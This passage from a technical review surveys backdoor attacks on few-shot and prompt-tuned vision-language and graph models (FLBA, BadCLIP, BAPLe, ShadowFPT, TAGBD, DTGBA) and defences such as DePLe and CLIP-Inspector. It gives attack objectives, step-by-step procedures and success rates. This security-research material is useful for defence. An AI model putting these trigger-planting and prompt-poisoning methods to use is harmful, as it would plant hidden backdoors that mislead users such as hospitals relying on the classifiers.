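| Label-Consistent | pastes a patch and makes the object harder to learn | correct | 14.5 / 55.1 | 26.4 / 62.3 | – |
| TUAP | pastes an optimised patch | correct | 34.8 / 64.9 | 77.1 / 58.6 | – |
| Hidden trigger | imitates a patched image's embedding | correct | 26.8 / 59.3 | 21.7 / 56.5 | – |
| FLBA | pulls target images towards the trigger, pushes others away | correct | 89.1 / 65.5 | 81.2 / 63.6 | 60.1 / 61.6 |

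A success rate of about 20% means that an attack had no effect, since even unpoisoned classifiers score 17% to 19%. They probably score that high because the count includes triggered images that already belong to the target class, which make up a fifth of the test images. If so, FLBA's 60.1% success rate on prototypical networks means that it redirected only about half of the images from the other four classes.

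FLBA has the highest success rate in every column, and its advantage is largest on prototypical networks, where the four dirty-label attacks only reduced clean accuracy. FLBA also reduced clean accuracy, by 5.9 points on Baseline++, 1.6 on MAML and 8.3 on prototypical networks. Refool, an older attack, caused the same loss on Baseline++ and had a 69.8% success rate there. FLBA's losses were larger with some of the six other learners in the paper's appendix. With LEO, a meta-learner, clean accuracy fell from 69.3% to 53.9%, and a user with a few trusted test images might well notice that something was wrong.

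FLBA also worked with a single image per class, with a success rate of 77.1%. BadNets can't work in that case, because a class that loses its only image to the attack has no clean example left. FLBA's success rate rose as the number of images increased and levelled off at about 15 images per class.

The trigger is hidden only during training. At test time the attacker pastes a visible 16 × 16 pixel patch over 3.6% of the photograph. Reducing the patch to 6 × 6 pixels lowered the success rate to 36.6%, while a 26 × 26 patch raised it to 99.1%.

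### Why prototypes resist better

Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack succeeds less often on prototypical networks because these networks do not update any parameters on the support set.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first measures how much a bird looks like an egret rather than a heron, and the second measures how far the picture lies along the trigger's direction. After the attack, the two egret pictures lie at (0.2, 0.3) and (1.8, 0.3), and the two heron pictures at (−0.2, −0.3) and (−1.8, −0.3). The first number varies from picture to picture, but the attacker has set the second to +0.3 for every egret and −0.3 for every heron. At test time, the patch moves a typical heron to (−1, 2).

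The prototypes are (1, 0.3) for egrets and (−1, −0.3) for herons. The squared distance from the patched heron is 6.89 to the egret prototype and 5.29 to the heron prototype, so the classifier still labels it a heron and the attack fails.

An unregularised linear probe trained to convergence finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Its score is proportional to 0.4 times the first number plus 0.6 times the second, and it predicts "egret" when the score is positive. The patched heron scores −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8, so the attack succeeds. Training gives the trigger's direction more weight because that direction separates the support images more reliably than the birds' appearance does. Averaging doesn't weight features by their reliability, so a faint change to the images stays faint in the classifier.

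This can't be the whole explanation, since FLBA reached only 60.4% on SKD, which belongs to the fine-tuning group. The comparison on prototypical networks also leaves out the three older clean-label attacks, because Liu and colleagues think these attacks need a classifier's output. But the hidden-trigger attack needs only embeddings, and Oldewage and colleagues showed that an attacker can optimise images directly against a prototype classifier, using adversarial support poisoning. How FLBA compares with its closest predecessor on prototypical networks is therefore unknown.

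### What the attacker has to control

FLBA has a much larger poisoning budget than the attacks it beats. Its attacker alters all 25 support images, whereas a clean-label attack like TUAP alters only the five images of the target class. When Liu and colleagues restricted FLBA's attack on Baseline++, it became weaker.

| Images altered, out of 25 | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
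| the 5 of the target class | 54.0% | 67.1% |
| the 20 of the other classes | 73.8% | 69.4% |
| all 25 | 89.1% | 65.5% |

Surprisingly, altering only the other classes worked better than altering only the target class. If four classes are all pushed away from the trigger, the model presumably assigns a triggered image to the fifth. An attacker could thus plant a backdoor for "egret" without supplying any egret pictures, but would have to supply all 20 pictures of the other classes.

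TUAP, the attack of Zhao and colleagues, comes closest to FLBA on MAML, with a success rate of 77.1% against 81.2%. FLBA also has five points higher clean accuracy there, and its trigger is invisible in the support set. The TUAP attacker starts with a classifier trained on clean data and optimises a patch until the classifier assigns images from other classes to the target class. Because the patch already works on that classifier before any poisoning, some of the 77.1% may be evasion rather than the effect of a backdoor. Testing the same patch on an unpoisoned MAML learner would show how much.

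Altering more images doesn't always help the attacker. In their video experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that TUAP succeeded more than 60% of the time when they poisoned between 20% and 70% of the target class, but almost never when they poisoned all of it. They suspect that without clean examples, the network stops learning the class's real features, including those the trigger imitates.

FLBA also depends on the attacker knowing the encoder, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. When they crafted the images on one of three encoders and tested them on another, the average success rate was about 20%, the same as if the attack had no effect. Combining image changes from several encoders raised the rate to over 40%. The limitation matters less when the target uses a public encoder like CLIP.

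In the tests of FLBA against defences, the victim kept training the poisoned classifier. Ten more rounds on the original, unaltered support images left the attack's success rate above 80%, and ten rounds on images from another dataset left it at 77.5%. These results are less worrying than they look because the attacker never alters the pretrained model, so a user who has clean images can discard the adapted classifier and adapt the pretrained model again. If the classifier uses prototypes, replacing the images removes the poison completely.

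Changes in brightness, contrast, saturation or hue lowered the success rate by at most about one point. Neural Cleanse, which is designed to reconstruct triggers and flags scores above 2 as suspicious, missed both FLBA (0.67) and WaNet (1.04).

### Current encoders and newer attacks

FLBA did even better on CLIP than on ResNet12. The appendix gives results for four of CLIP's image encoders, again on miniImageNet.

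| CLIP image encoder | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 94.4% | 81.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Clean accuracy | 86.6% | 91.1% | 95.4% | 95.9% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP arranges clean images so neatly by class that an optimised trigger can move well away from all of them. If this is right, better encoders make the trigger easier to learn, because the classifier no longer has to separate two nearly identical points. The table has no figures for unpoisoned classifiers, so it doesn't show how much the attack reduced clean accuracy. The experiment attacked only the image encoders. A classifier that also uses CLIP's text embeddings would have a part that the altered images can't change, which could weaken the backdoor.

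More recent work has mostly moved to other entry points. In some attacks, the attacker runs the adaptation, which is how Bai and colleagues reached success rates above 99% on most datasets. *SABRE-FL* (2025) studies federated prompt learning, in which several parties train one prompt together and a malicious party puts an imperceptible trigger in its own data. *CBV* (2026) is closer to support-set poisoning because its attacker publishes a dataset of natural-looking images and has no access to the victim's model. However, it targets vision-language models that generate text and isn't specific to few-shot adaptation. There seems to be no published successor to FLBA that hides a trigger in only part of a support set for a current encoder.

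### An attacker with one image

The birdwatcher can't tell from FLBA's results how much harm one bad picture can do. The attack would still be possible with one picture, because the objective for each image contains only that image, the trigger and the encoder. An attacker who places one egret picture online could compute the right change without seeing the other 24. With prototypes, however, that picture would move the egret average only a fifth as far as five similarly altered ones would, and even with five, the attack had limited success on Baseline++, at 54.0%.

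The small percentages reported for attacks on large datasets are misleading here. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label backdoor that requires only some typical examples of the target class and poisons 0.05% of the training set. In a training set of 50,000 images, that is 25 images, as many as the birdwatcher has in total.

There is a proof that a single example can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, consider an attacker who has never seen the training data. For a linear classifier with two classes, the attacker picks a random direction, adds one example of length r in that direction with the label of their choice, and later adds a multiple of the same vector to test inputs. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to all the clean data, so little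 in the training set counteracts the poison. The backdoor works with high probability if

r > ½ · (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

where n is the number of clean examples, R is the length of the longest one, C sets how closely the classifier fits the data, and τ is a limit on the cosine similarity between the poison and any clean example.

The formula shows why this doesn't carry over to a few-shot classifier on CLIP. With C = 1 and 24 clean 1,024-dimensional embeddings of length 1, a random direction stays below τ = 0.1 for all 24 with a probability of about 97%, and r then has to be at least 2.8. If the user scales all embeddings to length 1, no image can meet this condition. Even without the scaling, the attacker would have to find an image that the encoder places in exactly the chosen direction, and Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest that realistic images with a prescribed embedding are hard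 to find.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and shorter poisons often worked in practice. Peinemann and colleagues achieved perfect backdoors with one poisoned example in their experiments on raw data. On CIFAR-10, the poison was no longer than the longest clean image, but the change to each test image was about four times that length. They didn't study whether a user would notice.

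The BadNets result on BioMedCLIP is still the best evidence that a few altered images can be enough, since one or two per class produced a nearly perfect backdoor. Those images carried a patch and a wrong label, though, so a radiologist looking through the set could probably have spotted them. FLBA avoids both signs but requires control of the whole support set. It is therefore a realistic threat to someone who downloads a ready-made folder of labelled bird pictures from a stranger, but much less of a threat to someone who collects 25 pictures from 25 websites.

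## Attackers who supply the learned prompt

A stranger could offer the birdwatcher a finished prompt instead of labelled pictures. She might download vectors somebody has posted for waterbirds, or send her 25 pictures to a company that trains the vectors for her. In both cases her copy of CLIP is genuine and her own pictures may be clean. But whoever trained the prompt chose the training loss, and may have planted a response to a trigger.

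An attacker who supplies the prompt has an easier task than one who poisons the data. The supplier runs the training and can adjust the prompt and the trigger together until the backdoor works, whereas a data poisoner has to predict how the altered images will affect the victim's training. The supplier can also give every triggered image a wrong label, because the user receives only the prompt and not the training data. The FLBA attacker had to hide the trigger in correctly labelled images that a user might inspect. A 99% success rate for a supplied prompt is therefore not evidence that a data poisoner could do as well.

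### BadCLIP and prompts that depend on the image

Bai and colleagues built their attack, BadCLIP, on CoCoOp, a successor to CoOp in which a small network writes a new prompt for each image. The network has two layers. It takes the image's embedding and produces four context vectors, which go in front of the class name. Both of CLIP's encoders stay frozen, and the attacker trains only the network's weights θ and the trigger δ, a faint pattern of noise that covers the whole image. The objective is to

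minimise the average of −log p(y_p | x + δ) − log p(y | x)

where p(c | x) is the probability that the classifier gives class c for image x, y is the true label and y_p is the attacker's class. No pixel value in δ may exceed a limit ε. This is the usual backdoor objective, but the attacker now minimises it directly instead of choosing data and leaving the rest to the victim.

1. The attacker sets θ at random, holds it fixed, and trains δ for three passes through the data.
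2. The attacker then trains θ and δ together for ten passes, using every training image both with and without the trigger.
3. The user gets the network, and the attacker keeps δ.

Bai and colleagues give ε, the limit on the perturbation, as 4. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) re-ran the attack with a limit of 4/255, which is four levels on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file and half of what FLBA allowed. A smaller limit would also work, since the attack's success hardly changed for any limit above one level.

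Bai and colleagues ran tests on 11 datasets. For each one, they trained on 16 images per class from half of the classes and kept the other half as new classes. The table gives averages.

| Method | Clean accuracy, training classes | Attack success, training classes | Clean accuracy, new classes | Attack success, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.34% | – | 74.22% | – |
| CoOp | 82.69% | – | 63.22% | – |
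| CoCoOp | 80.47% | – | 71.69% | – |
| Backdoor in a fixed prompt | 76.19% | 95.31% | 62.73% | 2.21% |
| BadCLIP | 79.55% | 99.52% | 69.86% | 99.02% |

On the training classes, BadCLIP's clean accuracy is on average about one point lower than CoCoOp's, a drop few users would notice. The one exception is the new classes of OxfordPets, where its clean accuracy was 84.03%, against 97.69% for CoCoOp and 97.26% for CLIP with no further training.

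A backdoor in a single prompt used for all images works nearly as well as BadCLIP on the classes that the attacker trained on, but fails on others. In BadCLIP, the trigger changes the prompt. Jindal and colleagues found that the embeddings of clean and triggered images largely overlap, while the context vectors for triggered images form a tight cluster. The network evidently amplifies a slight shift in the image embedding into a large shift in the context vectors, and this amplification doesn't depend on which classes the user has.

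A supplier doesn't need the user's data. Bai and colleagues trained a network and trigger on ImageNet, and the attack succeeded on 99.98% of triggered images from ten other datasets, including food and satellite photographs. Even with one training image per class, its success rate was 88% to 98% on the three datasets they tried.

Two different attacks are called BadCLIP. Liang and colleagues' version, which appeared at about the same time as Bai and colleagues', poisons the image–text pairs used in contrastive training and so corrupts the model itself, whereas Bai and colleagues' leaves both encoders unchanged. Khan and colleagues confuse the two, citing Liang and colleagues for an attack that couples image triggers with prompt embeddings, which better describes Bai and colleagues' work.

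### BAPLe and medical models

*BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to medical models built like CLIP. Its prompt is a single set of vectors for all images, as in CoOp. The attacker trains these vectors together with an imperceptible noise pattern of at most 8/255, again with one loss term for clean images and one for triggered ones. The trigger also includes a visible 24 × 24 pixel patch in the bottom-left corner, which resembles the marks that often appear on medical images.

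The experiments used the same set-up as the earlier BadNets figures, with 32 images per class and 5% of them poisoned. MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP classified X-rays from three datasets, and PLIP and QuiltNet classified tissue images from three others. For comparison, Hanif and colleagues also trained prompts with three older attacks (BadNets, WaNet and FIBA), whose triggers don't adapt to the prompt. Each row of the table compares BAPLe with the best of these three, using the figures from Khan and colleagues' later re-run of BAPLe.

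| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy, clean prompt | Clean accuracy, BAPLe | Success, best older attack | Success, BAPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 82.2% | 81.3% | 51.1% | 99.6% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 60.3% | 61.0% | 37.3% | 99.5% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 58.5% | 47.2% | 29.2% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 84.3% | 84.1% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 58.2% | 63.6% | 94.2% | 99.9% |
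| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 35.1% | 36.8% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| PLIP, Kather | 90.8% | 87.8% | 60.1% | 98.2% |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 81.1% | 83.4% | 74.8% | 96.4% |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 92.0% | 90.2% | 62.3% | 96.8% |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 89.9% | 89.3% | 18.5% | 95.5% |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 82.9% | 81.0% | 75.7% | 90.5% |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 90.6% | 90.3% | 54.7% | 82.0% |

BAPLe averages 96.4% and the best older attack 63.0%. This gap is the closest thing to a measurement of how much an attacker gains by controlling training. BAPLe's results require the attacker to train the prompt, whereas the older attacks only require planting mislabelled images with a ready-made trigger, because the victim's ordinary training installs the backdoor.

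The comparison is imperfect because BAPLe also uses a different patch from BadNets. On PLIP and Kather, BAPLe's patch alone succeeded 82.8% of the time, well above BadNets's 60.1%. The noise alone reached 93.7%, and the two together reached 99.9%. The re-run also differs from the original results in places, most of all for QuiltNet on DigestPath, where it found 82.0% and Hanif and colleagues had reported 94.8%.

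### A poisoning limit that doesn't bind

Khan and colleagues assume that the attacker can poison only a small fraction of the training data. In their two scenarios, a hospital either sends clean labelled images to a malicious service and gets a prompt back, or downloads a malicious prompt from a public repository such as Hugging Face. The attacker trains the prompt in both cases, so nothing limits the poisoned share to 5%. Bai and colleagues assume the same kind of attacker and put the trigger on every training image.

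The limit would matter to an attacker who plants images in a dataset and waits for a hospital to train on it. That attacker couldn't adjust the prompt and the noise together. They could develop the noise in a private run and then plant mislabelled images that carry it. This might well work on a public model, but neither BAPLe paper tests it.

The 5% poisoning rate also makes BAPLe look weaker with few images than it probably is. With PLIP on the nine-class Kather dataset, its success rate fell from 99.9% with 32 images per class to 61.3% with eight and 0.8% with two. Two images per class make 18 in total, and 5% of 18 is less than one image, so the attack presumably failed because it had almost no images to carry the trigger. A malicious service would poison a larger share, as BadCLIP does with one image per class.

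The original paper is also inconsistent about the poisoning rate, equating 5% with 8 of Kather's 288 training images, which is 2.8%. The difference is small in practice, since the attack success rate was already 95.2% at a poisoning rate of 3%, up from 58.6% at 1%.

### Moving a prompt to another model

A prompt posted in a repository may end up on a model other than the one its maker used. In *BAPLe++*, Khan and colleagues made the first study of whether a backdoor in a medical prompt survives such a move. They trained a prompt and a trigger on a source model and applied both, unchanged, to a target model. Two measures describe the result:

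CAD = accuracy(target's own prompt) − accuracy(source's prompt)

BAD = success(target's own prompt and trigger) − success(source's prompt and trigger)

All four quantities are measured on the target model. CAD stands for clean accuracy difference and BAD for backdoor accuracy difference. Values near zero mean that little accuracy was lost in the transfer.

The backdoor was transferred only within two pairs of models, MedCLIP with BioMedCLIP and PLIP with QuiltNet. Its success rate fell by less than 10 points on the X-ray datasets when it was transferred from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, but it became much weaker in the other direction. Transfer between PLIP and QuiltNet depended much more on the dataset than on the direction. The backdoor transferred worst on Kather and best on DigestPath, where BAD was close to zero.

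The difference between the two X-ray models may be due more to the target model than to the prompt. BioMedCLIP seems easier to backdoor than MedCLIP, since each of the three older attacks succeeded more often against it on every X-ray dataset. It would not be surprising if an imperfectly matched prompt also did better on BioMedCLIP.

A BAD near zero doesn't always indicate a serious threat, because BAD is a difference and can be small when the target's own backdoor was weak. QuiltNet on DigestPath had the lowest success rate in the table. Clean accuracy also fell substantially when prompts moved between models on DigestPath, so a hospital that tested such a prompt on a few of its own images might reject it as inaccurate without suspecting a backdoor. BAD is also measured with the prompt and trigger transferred together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

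### Prompts that several parties train

Prompts can also spread through federated prompt learning, where a server averages the participants' copies of a prompt and sends the result back. In *BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), malicious participants trained a trigger and a prompt together and submitted the prompt. The averaged prompt carried the backdoor to honest participants, with attack success rates above 90%.

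Averaging should dilute a single malicious prompt, just as it dilutes a single picture in a prototype. *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by relying mainly on the trigger. Before the joint training starts, the attacker optimises the trigger on the frozen image encoder so that the embedding of any image carrying it moves towards the target class's ordinary sentence embedding. The malicious prompt then needs only a small change and stays close to the honest ones, so a server that looks only for unusual prompts would probably miss it. With one malicious participant among 20, the attack succeeded on 90.36% of triggered images.

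### Repairing a suspect prompt

Khan and colleagues also propose a defence, DePLe, for a user who has a suspect prompt and a small set of clean labelled images. It trains a new prompt from scratch, with both encoders frozen, to

minimise L_ce − (1/C) · Σ ‖t′_c − t_c‖²

L_ce is the cross-entropy loss on the clean images. The sum runs over the C classes, where t_c is the text embedding of class c under the new prompt and t′_c is its embedding under the suspect prompt. Because of the minus sign, training pushes t_c and t′_c apart. The embeddings have length 1, so each squared distance is at most 4, and the second term can't grow without limit and outweigh the first.

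The table compares DePLe with four ways of altering test images before classification, none of which needs labels or training: Gaussian blur, JPEG compression at quality 30, a median filter, and pixel deflection, which replaces some pixels with nearby ones. The results are averages over the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

| Defence against BAPLe | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
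| none | 74.7% | 96.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| JPEG compression | 69.4% | 66.2% |
| median filter | 73.7% | 81.0% |
| pixel deflection | 47.1% | 64.1% |
| DePLe | 76.8% | 39.6% |

Attack success was lowest under DePLe in nine of the 12 cases. Its best result was with MedCLIP on COVID, where it reduced attack success from 99.6% to 5.1%, while no image transformation got below 52%. It did worst with QuiltNet on Kather, where 66.6% of triggered images were still assigned to the attacker's class, compared with 45.3% under JPEG compression. However, JPEG compression lowered clean accuracy there by nearly 12 points, while DePLe raised it by seven.

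The transformations probably do poorly because they are designed to destroy fine noise, and BAPLe's patch survives a little blurring. Pixel deflection raised attack success in three of the tissue experiments, in one from 82.0% to 99.1%. In all of these tests, the attacker didn't expect a defence, and Khan and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

If a hospital relied on DePLe to repair a prompt, an attacker could still fool its classifier 39.6% of the time on average, which is a high rate for a repaired prompt.

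### Why not train a fresh prompt?

A user with clean labelled images could discard the suspect prompt and train a new one by the ordinary method. DePLe saves no work, since it also trains a prompt from scratch. It also doesn't preserve anything useful the supplier may have learned from a larger dataset, because it moves the new prompt away from the supplier's. Khan and colleagues say that keeping the old prompt as a reference discourages the new one from learning the same association with the trigger. But the clean images contain no trigger, so there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce that association.

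The DePLe paper includes at least part of this comparison, because removing the second loss term and training with cross-entropy alone amounts to training a fresh prompt. Without that term, DePLe's gains in clean accuracy disappeared. The paper doesn't report attack success for that test, and its main results don't include triggered images under a clean prompt. Referring to the suspect prompt during training may therefore improve accuracy without making the classifier any safer.

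It isn't certain that a fresh prompt would be safe, either. BAPLe's prompt is the same for every image, so the trigger can act only through the image embedding. Suppose the birdwatcher had a prompt of this type, and let f′ be the embedding of a heron photograph with the trigger. The classifier prefers "egret" to "heron" if

f′ · (t_egret − t_heron) > 0

A fresh prompt changes the two text embeddings but not f′. It removes the backdoor if the trigger moved the photograph's embedding in a direction that only the malicious prompt links to egrets. If the trigger instead moved the embedding toward where CLIP normally places egrets, the attack was partly evasion and will still work.

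The QuiltNet result on Kather suggests evasion. DePLe's new prompt classified 96.2% of clean images correctly, so if its errors were spread evenly over the other eight classes, only about 0.5% of images would land in any particular wrong class. With the trigger, 66.6% landed in the target class. The new prompt was trained without the trigger and pushed away from the malicious prompt, so it is very unlikely to have kept the backdoor. More likely, the trigger fools the frozen encoder, although pushing the text embeddings into unusual positions might also have made them easier to exploit. ShadowFPT's trigger targets the ordinary class sentence from the start, so replacing the prompt is unlikely to remove its effect.

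 That trigger would probably keep some of its effect under any prompt that classifies egrets correctly.

Triggers that nobody optimised against the encoder are less of a worry. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts that consist of a trained border of pixels around the image. With a malicious border, CLIP assigned 99.99% of CIFAR-10 images with a small black-and-white patch to the attacker's class. With a clean border, the figure was 9.93%. A tenth of the images belong to that class anyway, so the patch had no effect. CLIP also kept its clean accuracy with no border at all, so the user did not need one.

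The remaining reason not to train afresh is the resources it takes. Huang and colleagues argue that users with the resources to vet a prompt wouldn't need a prompt service. This is less convincing for users who already have clean labels, because a method like LP++ fits a classifier in seconds without a supplied prompt.

### Checking a prompt without labels

A user who downloads a prompt because they have no labelled images can't train a replacement, but they can still have the prompt checked for a backdoor. CLIP-Inspector, a method from Jindal and colleagues, does this using the delivered model and about 1,000 unlabelled images of subjects outside the user's task.

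1. For each class, the auditor starts with random noise of at most 4/255.
2. In 32 steps, the auditor adjusts the noise to raise that class's score above the highest competing score on the unlabelled images.
3. The auditor records how often the finished noise works on other images and how low the loss fell along the way.
4. If one class is far easier to reach than the rest, the auditor flags the model and names that class as the probable target.

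Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models, 40 of them backdoored, and judged 47 correctly. They missed two backdoors and flagged one clean model. All three errors were on datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart. The scan covered up to 50 candidate classes, always including the true target, and took under an hour on one graphics processor. At that speed, scanning all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take most of a day.

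The scan also suggests that noise as faint as BadCLIP's can't do much without the malicious network. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the reconstructed noise for the target class worked on 94.7% of images with the BadCLIP model and 7.5% with a clean one. No class exceeded 34% with the clean model. A fresh prompt should therefore remove most of BadCLIP's backdoor, though this may not hold for BAPLe. A longer search might also find more effective noise.

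If the user does have some clean labelled images, the auditor can add the reconstructed noise to them and train the prompt to classify them correctly. This lowered BadCLIP's success rate from 98.48% to 7.61% and reduced clean accuracy by less than half a point. In Bai and colleagues' own test on Caltech101, the success rate stayed at 98.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and fell only to 89.2% after CleanCLIP, a method for cleaning poisoned encoders.

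An attacker who knows about the scan can train the model to ignore patterns that merely resemble the trigger. When Jindal and colleagues tried this, the attacker's success rate fell from 99% to 64%. They count eight of the ten resulting models as detected. They exclude one from that count because its reconstructed noise worked on fewer than half of the images, but they include another for which this is also true, so seven would be more consistent.

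A supplier that keeps the model and sells access to it can hide a backdoor from customers' tests. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024) describes a cloud provider that turns the backdoor on by adding an extra "switch" vector to its prompt. Without the vector, the model correctly classifies even images that contain the trigger, so the provider can leave the vector out while customers test the model and add it afterwards.

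## Attacks on models that join graphs and text

An attacker can tamper with the text and links of a text-attributed graph as well as its labels, whereas a labelled photograph has only pixels and a label to change. Cora, a citation graph that most researchers in this area use for testing, has 2,708 papers as nodes, 5,278 citations as links and seven subjects as classes. To make a classifier assign a paper to the wrong subject, an attacker can rewrite its abstract or publish a few new papers that cite it. Adding citing papers works because models like GraphCLIP classify a node from the subgraph around it, so new neighbours alter its embedding. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) suggests the same method for manipulating paper rankings.

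### What replaces a pixel limit

| Change | Example in a citation graph | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| Node text | rewriting an abstract or adding a sentence | number of nodes, readability, similarity to the old text |
| Links | adding a citation | number of links per node, similarity of the linked papers |
| Added nodes | publishing papers that cite the target | number of new nodes per target, readability of their text |
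| Labels | filing a paper under another subject | number of nodes, or no changes at all |

Pixel norms have no direct counterpart for graphs and text. Shifting a pixel value by one level is always a small change, but swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A link either exists or doesn't, so it can't change by a small amount. If the attacker adds nodes, the new graph is larger than the old one, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

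The model turns each text into a vector, and limiting how far that vector moves would be easy, but attackers can't edit it directly. Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* that deployed systems take in raw text and compute the vectors internally. An attacker who knows which vector would cause the damage still has to find a text that produces it. Lu and colleagues met the same obstacle with images.

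Researchers therefore combine several limits. *Krait* (Song, Singh and Palanisamy, 2024) caps the number of poisoned nodes and the size of the trigger, a small group of nodes that the attacker attaches to each poisoned node. Others want the text to be readable and measure this by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each next word. The neighbourhood should also look plausible, which means that each node should keep roughly its usual number of links and that linked nodes should have similar texts, since papers mostly cite work on related subjects. A common defence, Prune, removes links between nodes whose text embeddings are too dissimilar.

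In a citation graph, each paper belongs to the subgraphs of all the papers near it, so altering one node can change several support examples. Counting altered nodes can therefore understate an attack. Lai and colleagues, who prove guarantees for GraphCLIP on Cora and CiteSeer, let the attacker change T support examples in any way. Under that rule, every support example that an edit changes should count towards T.

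### Poisoned training text

In *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined whether text alone is enough for a backdoor. In their attack, TAGBD, the attacker sees the training graph but not the victim's model. The attacker changes only the text of the inputs, adding no nodes or links, but also gives every poisoned node the target label, which makes this a dirty-label attack.

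1. The attacker trains a surrogate graph network and uses it to find unlabelled nodes whose class is most uncertain, taking some from every class.
2. A small network turns the surrogate's embedding of each chosen node into a new text embedding. The surrogate's embedding reflects the node's neighbours as well as its own text.
3. A pretrained decoder turns the new embedding into sentences.
4. The attacker overwrites the node's text with these sentences or appends them to it, and assigns the target label.
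5. The victim trains on the graph, and the attacker later adds generated text to the nodes that the victim should misclassify.

The attacker trains the generator to make the model predict the target class while preserving clean accuracy and keeping the new text's embedding close to the old one's. The table gives attack success rate, then clean accuracy, for a budget of 1% of the unlabelled training nodes.

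| Graph | Accuracy without attack | Overwriting | Appending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.82% | 100.00 / 86.72% | 99.63 / 86.72% |
| PubMed | 81.56% | 99.59 / 93.05% | 98.59 / 93.05% |
| OGB-arxiv | 57.27% | 99.52 / 59.74% | 96.47 / 64.71% |

The poisoned classifiers were more accurate than the clean ones by nine points on Cora and eleven on PubMed. Poisoning shouldn't raise accuracy that much, so the classifiers probably differed in some other way, and we can't learn much from these figures about how far the attack lowers accuracy. The success rates are more consistent. With overwriting, they stayed around 99% on five graph networks. Prune and a detector of unusual nodes hardly reduced them, as expected, since both look for the effects of inserted nodes and links. Appending was weaker in one case, on OGB-arxiv, where the detector lowered its success rate to 81.61%.

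The 1% budget can poison a large share of one subject's labelled examples. On Cora, the researchers count it as about 27 nodes. Only 10% of the nodes have labels, so if that means 10% of the whole graph, the victim has about 271 labelled papers, or an average of 39 per subject. If an attacker added 27 poisoned papers to a subject of that size, about two in five of its examples would be poisoned.

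The text is also less natural than its perplexity suggests. In one sample, the overwritten abstract is a single phrase about "the elimination of algorithms", repeated many times. Repetition is easy to predict, so it can lower perplexity, but a person would notice it immediately. An appended sample reads more like clumsy academic prose. Overwriting also makes the results harder to interpret, because a paper whose whole abstract now describes the target subject arguably belongs in that category. The main comparison does not include a result for the same text on an unpoisoned classifier, which would show how much of the success depends on poisoning.

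Using the neighbours helps the attack. On OGB-arxiv, the success rate with appended text fell from 93.2% to 76.3% when the generator used each node's text embedding instead. Picking nodes at random also lowered the rate, from 93.2% to 79.4%.

### Backdoors in graph prompts

Krait, the attack by Song and colleagues, targets a graph prompt of ten learned nodes attached to the subgraph around each node. A trigger is also a small group of nodes attached to a subgraph, so an attacker can generate one with ordinary prompt-tuning software and disguise it as a prompt.

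The attacker first looks for nodes that are easy to misclassify. The selection score is

(1 − share of neighbours with the node's own label) × (unevenness of the neighbours' labels)

and it is highest for a node whose neighbours nearly all belong to one other class. The attacker flips the labels of the chosen nodes and attaches triggers. One way to make the triggers is to tune them in advance on a separate copy of the software. The attacker can also tune them during the victim's own training, either before or after the benign prompt goes on. An extra loss term moves the poisoned nodes' embeddings towards the centre of the target class and away from the centre of their original class.

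Song and colleagues poisoned 0.15% to 2% of the training nodes. In some cases, the attack reached a 100% success rate with two poisoned nodes when redirecting one class to another, and with 22 when shifting every class to the next one in the list of labels. But the standard attack also requires the attacker to read node embeddings and supply the loss function for tuning, although a black-box version doesn't need the custom loss. The experiments used every node in each graph instead of a few-shot sample, and the triggers were vectors rather than readable text.

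The dual-trigger attack, DTGBA, is closer to few-shot practice. Xue and colleagues tested it on GraphCLIP with five or ten labelled nodes per class. The attacker tunes a prompt and publishes it on a platform such as Hugging Face, while the user gets the genuine GraphCLIP from a trusted source. The attacker knows the labelled data and even the texts of the nodes the user will classify.

1. A large language model makes small changes to the victim node's text that push it towards the target class.
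2. The attacker picks up to three other nodes from the existing graph and links one of them to the victim node. These nodes keep their genuine text, so there is nothing artificial about them to detect.
3. The attacker tunes the prompt to classify clean nodes correctly and triggered ones as the target class.
4. With the prompt fixed, the attacker improves the choice of nodes and links, then returns to step 3.

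The table shows results with five labelled nodes per class and three trigger nodes. GTA and UGBA are older graph attacks that Xue and colleagues restricted to structural changes. DTGBA++ adds random noise to the prompt and the graph during tuning so that the backdoor survives later changes. Its rows show the highest noise setting in each test. The last column shows results after the user has fine-tuned the prompt on ten clean nodes per class.

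| Graph and attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, none | 70.76% | – | – |
| Cora, GTA | 58.06% | 67.68% | 17.02% |
| Cora, UGBA | 57.50% | 68.89% | 16.15% |
| Cora, DTGBA | 67.99% | 92.88% | 55.72% |
| Cora, DTGBA++ | 69.75% | 98.63% | 72.81% |
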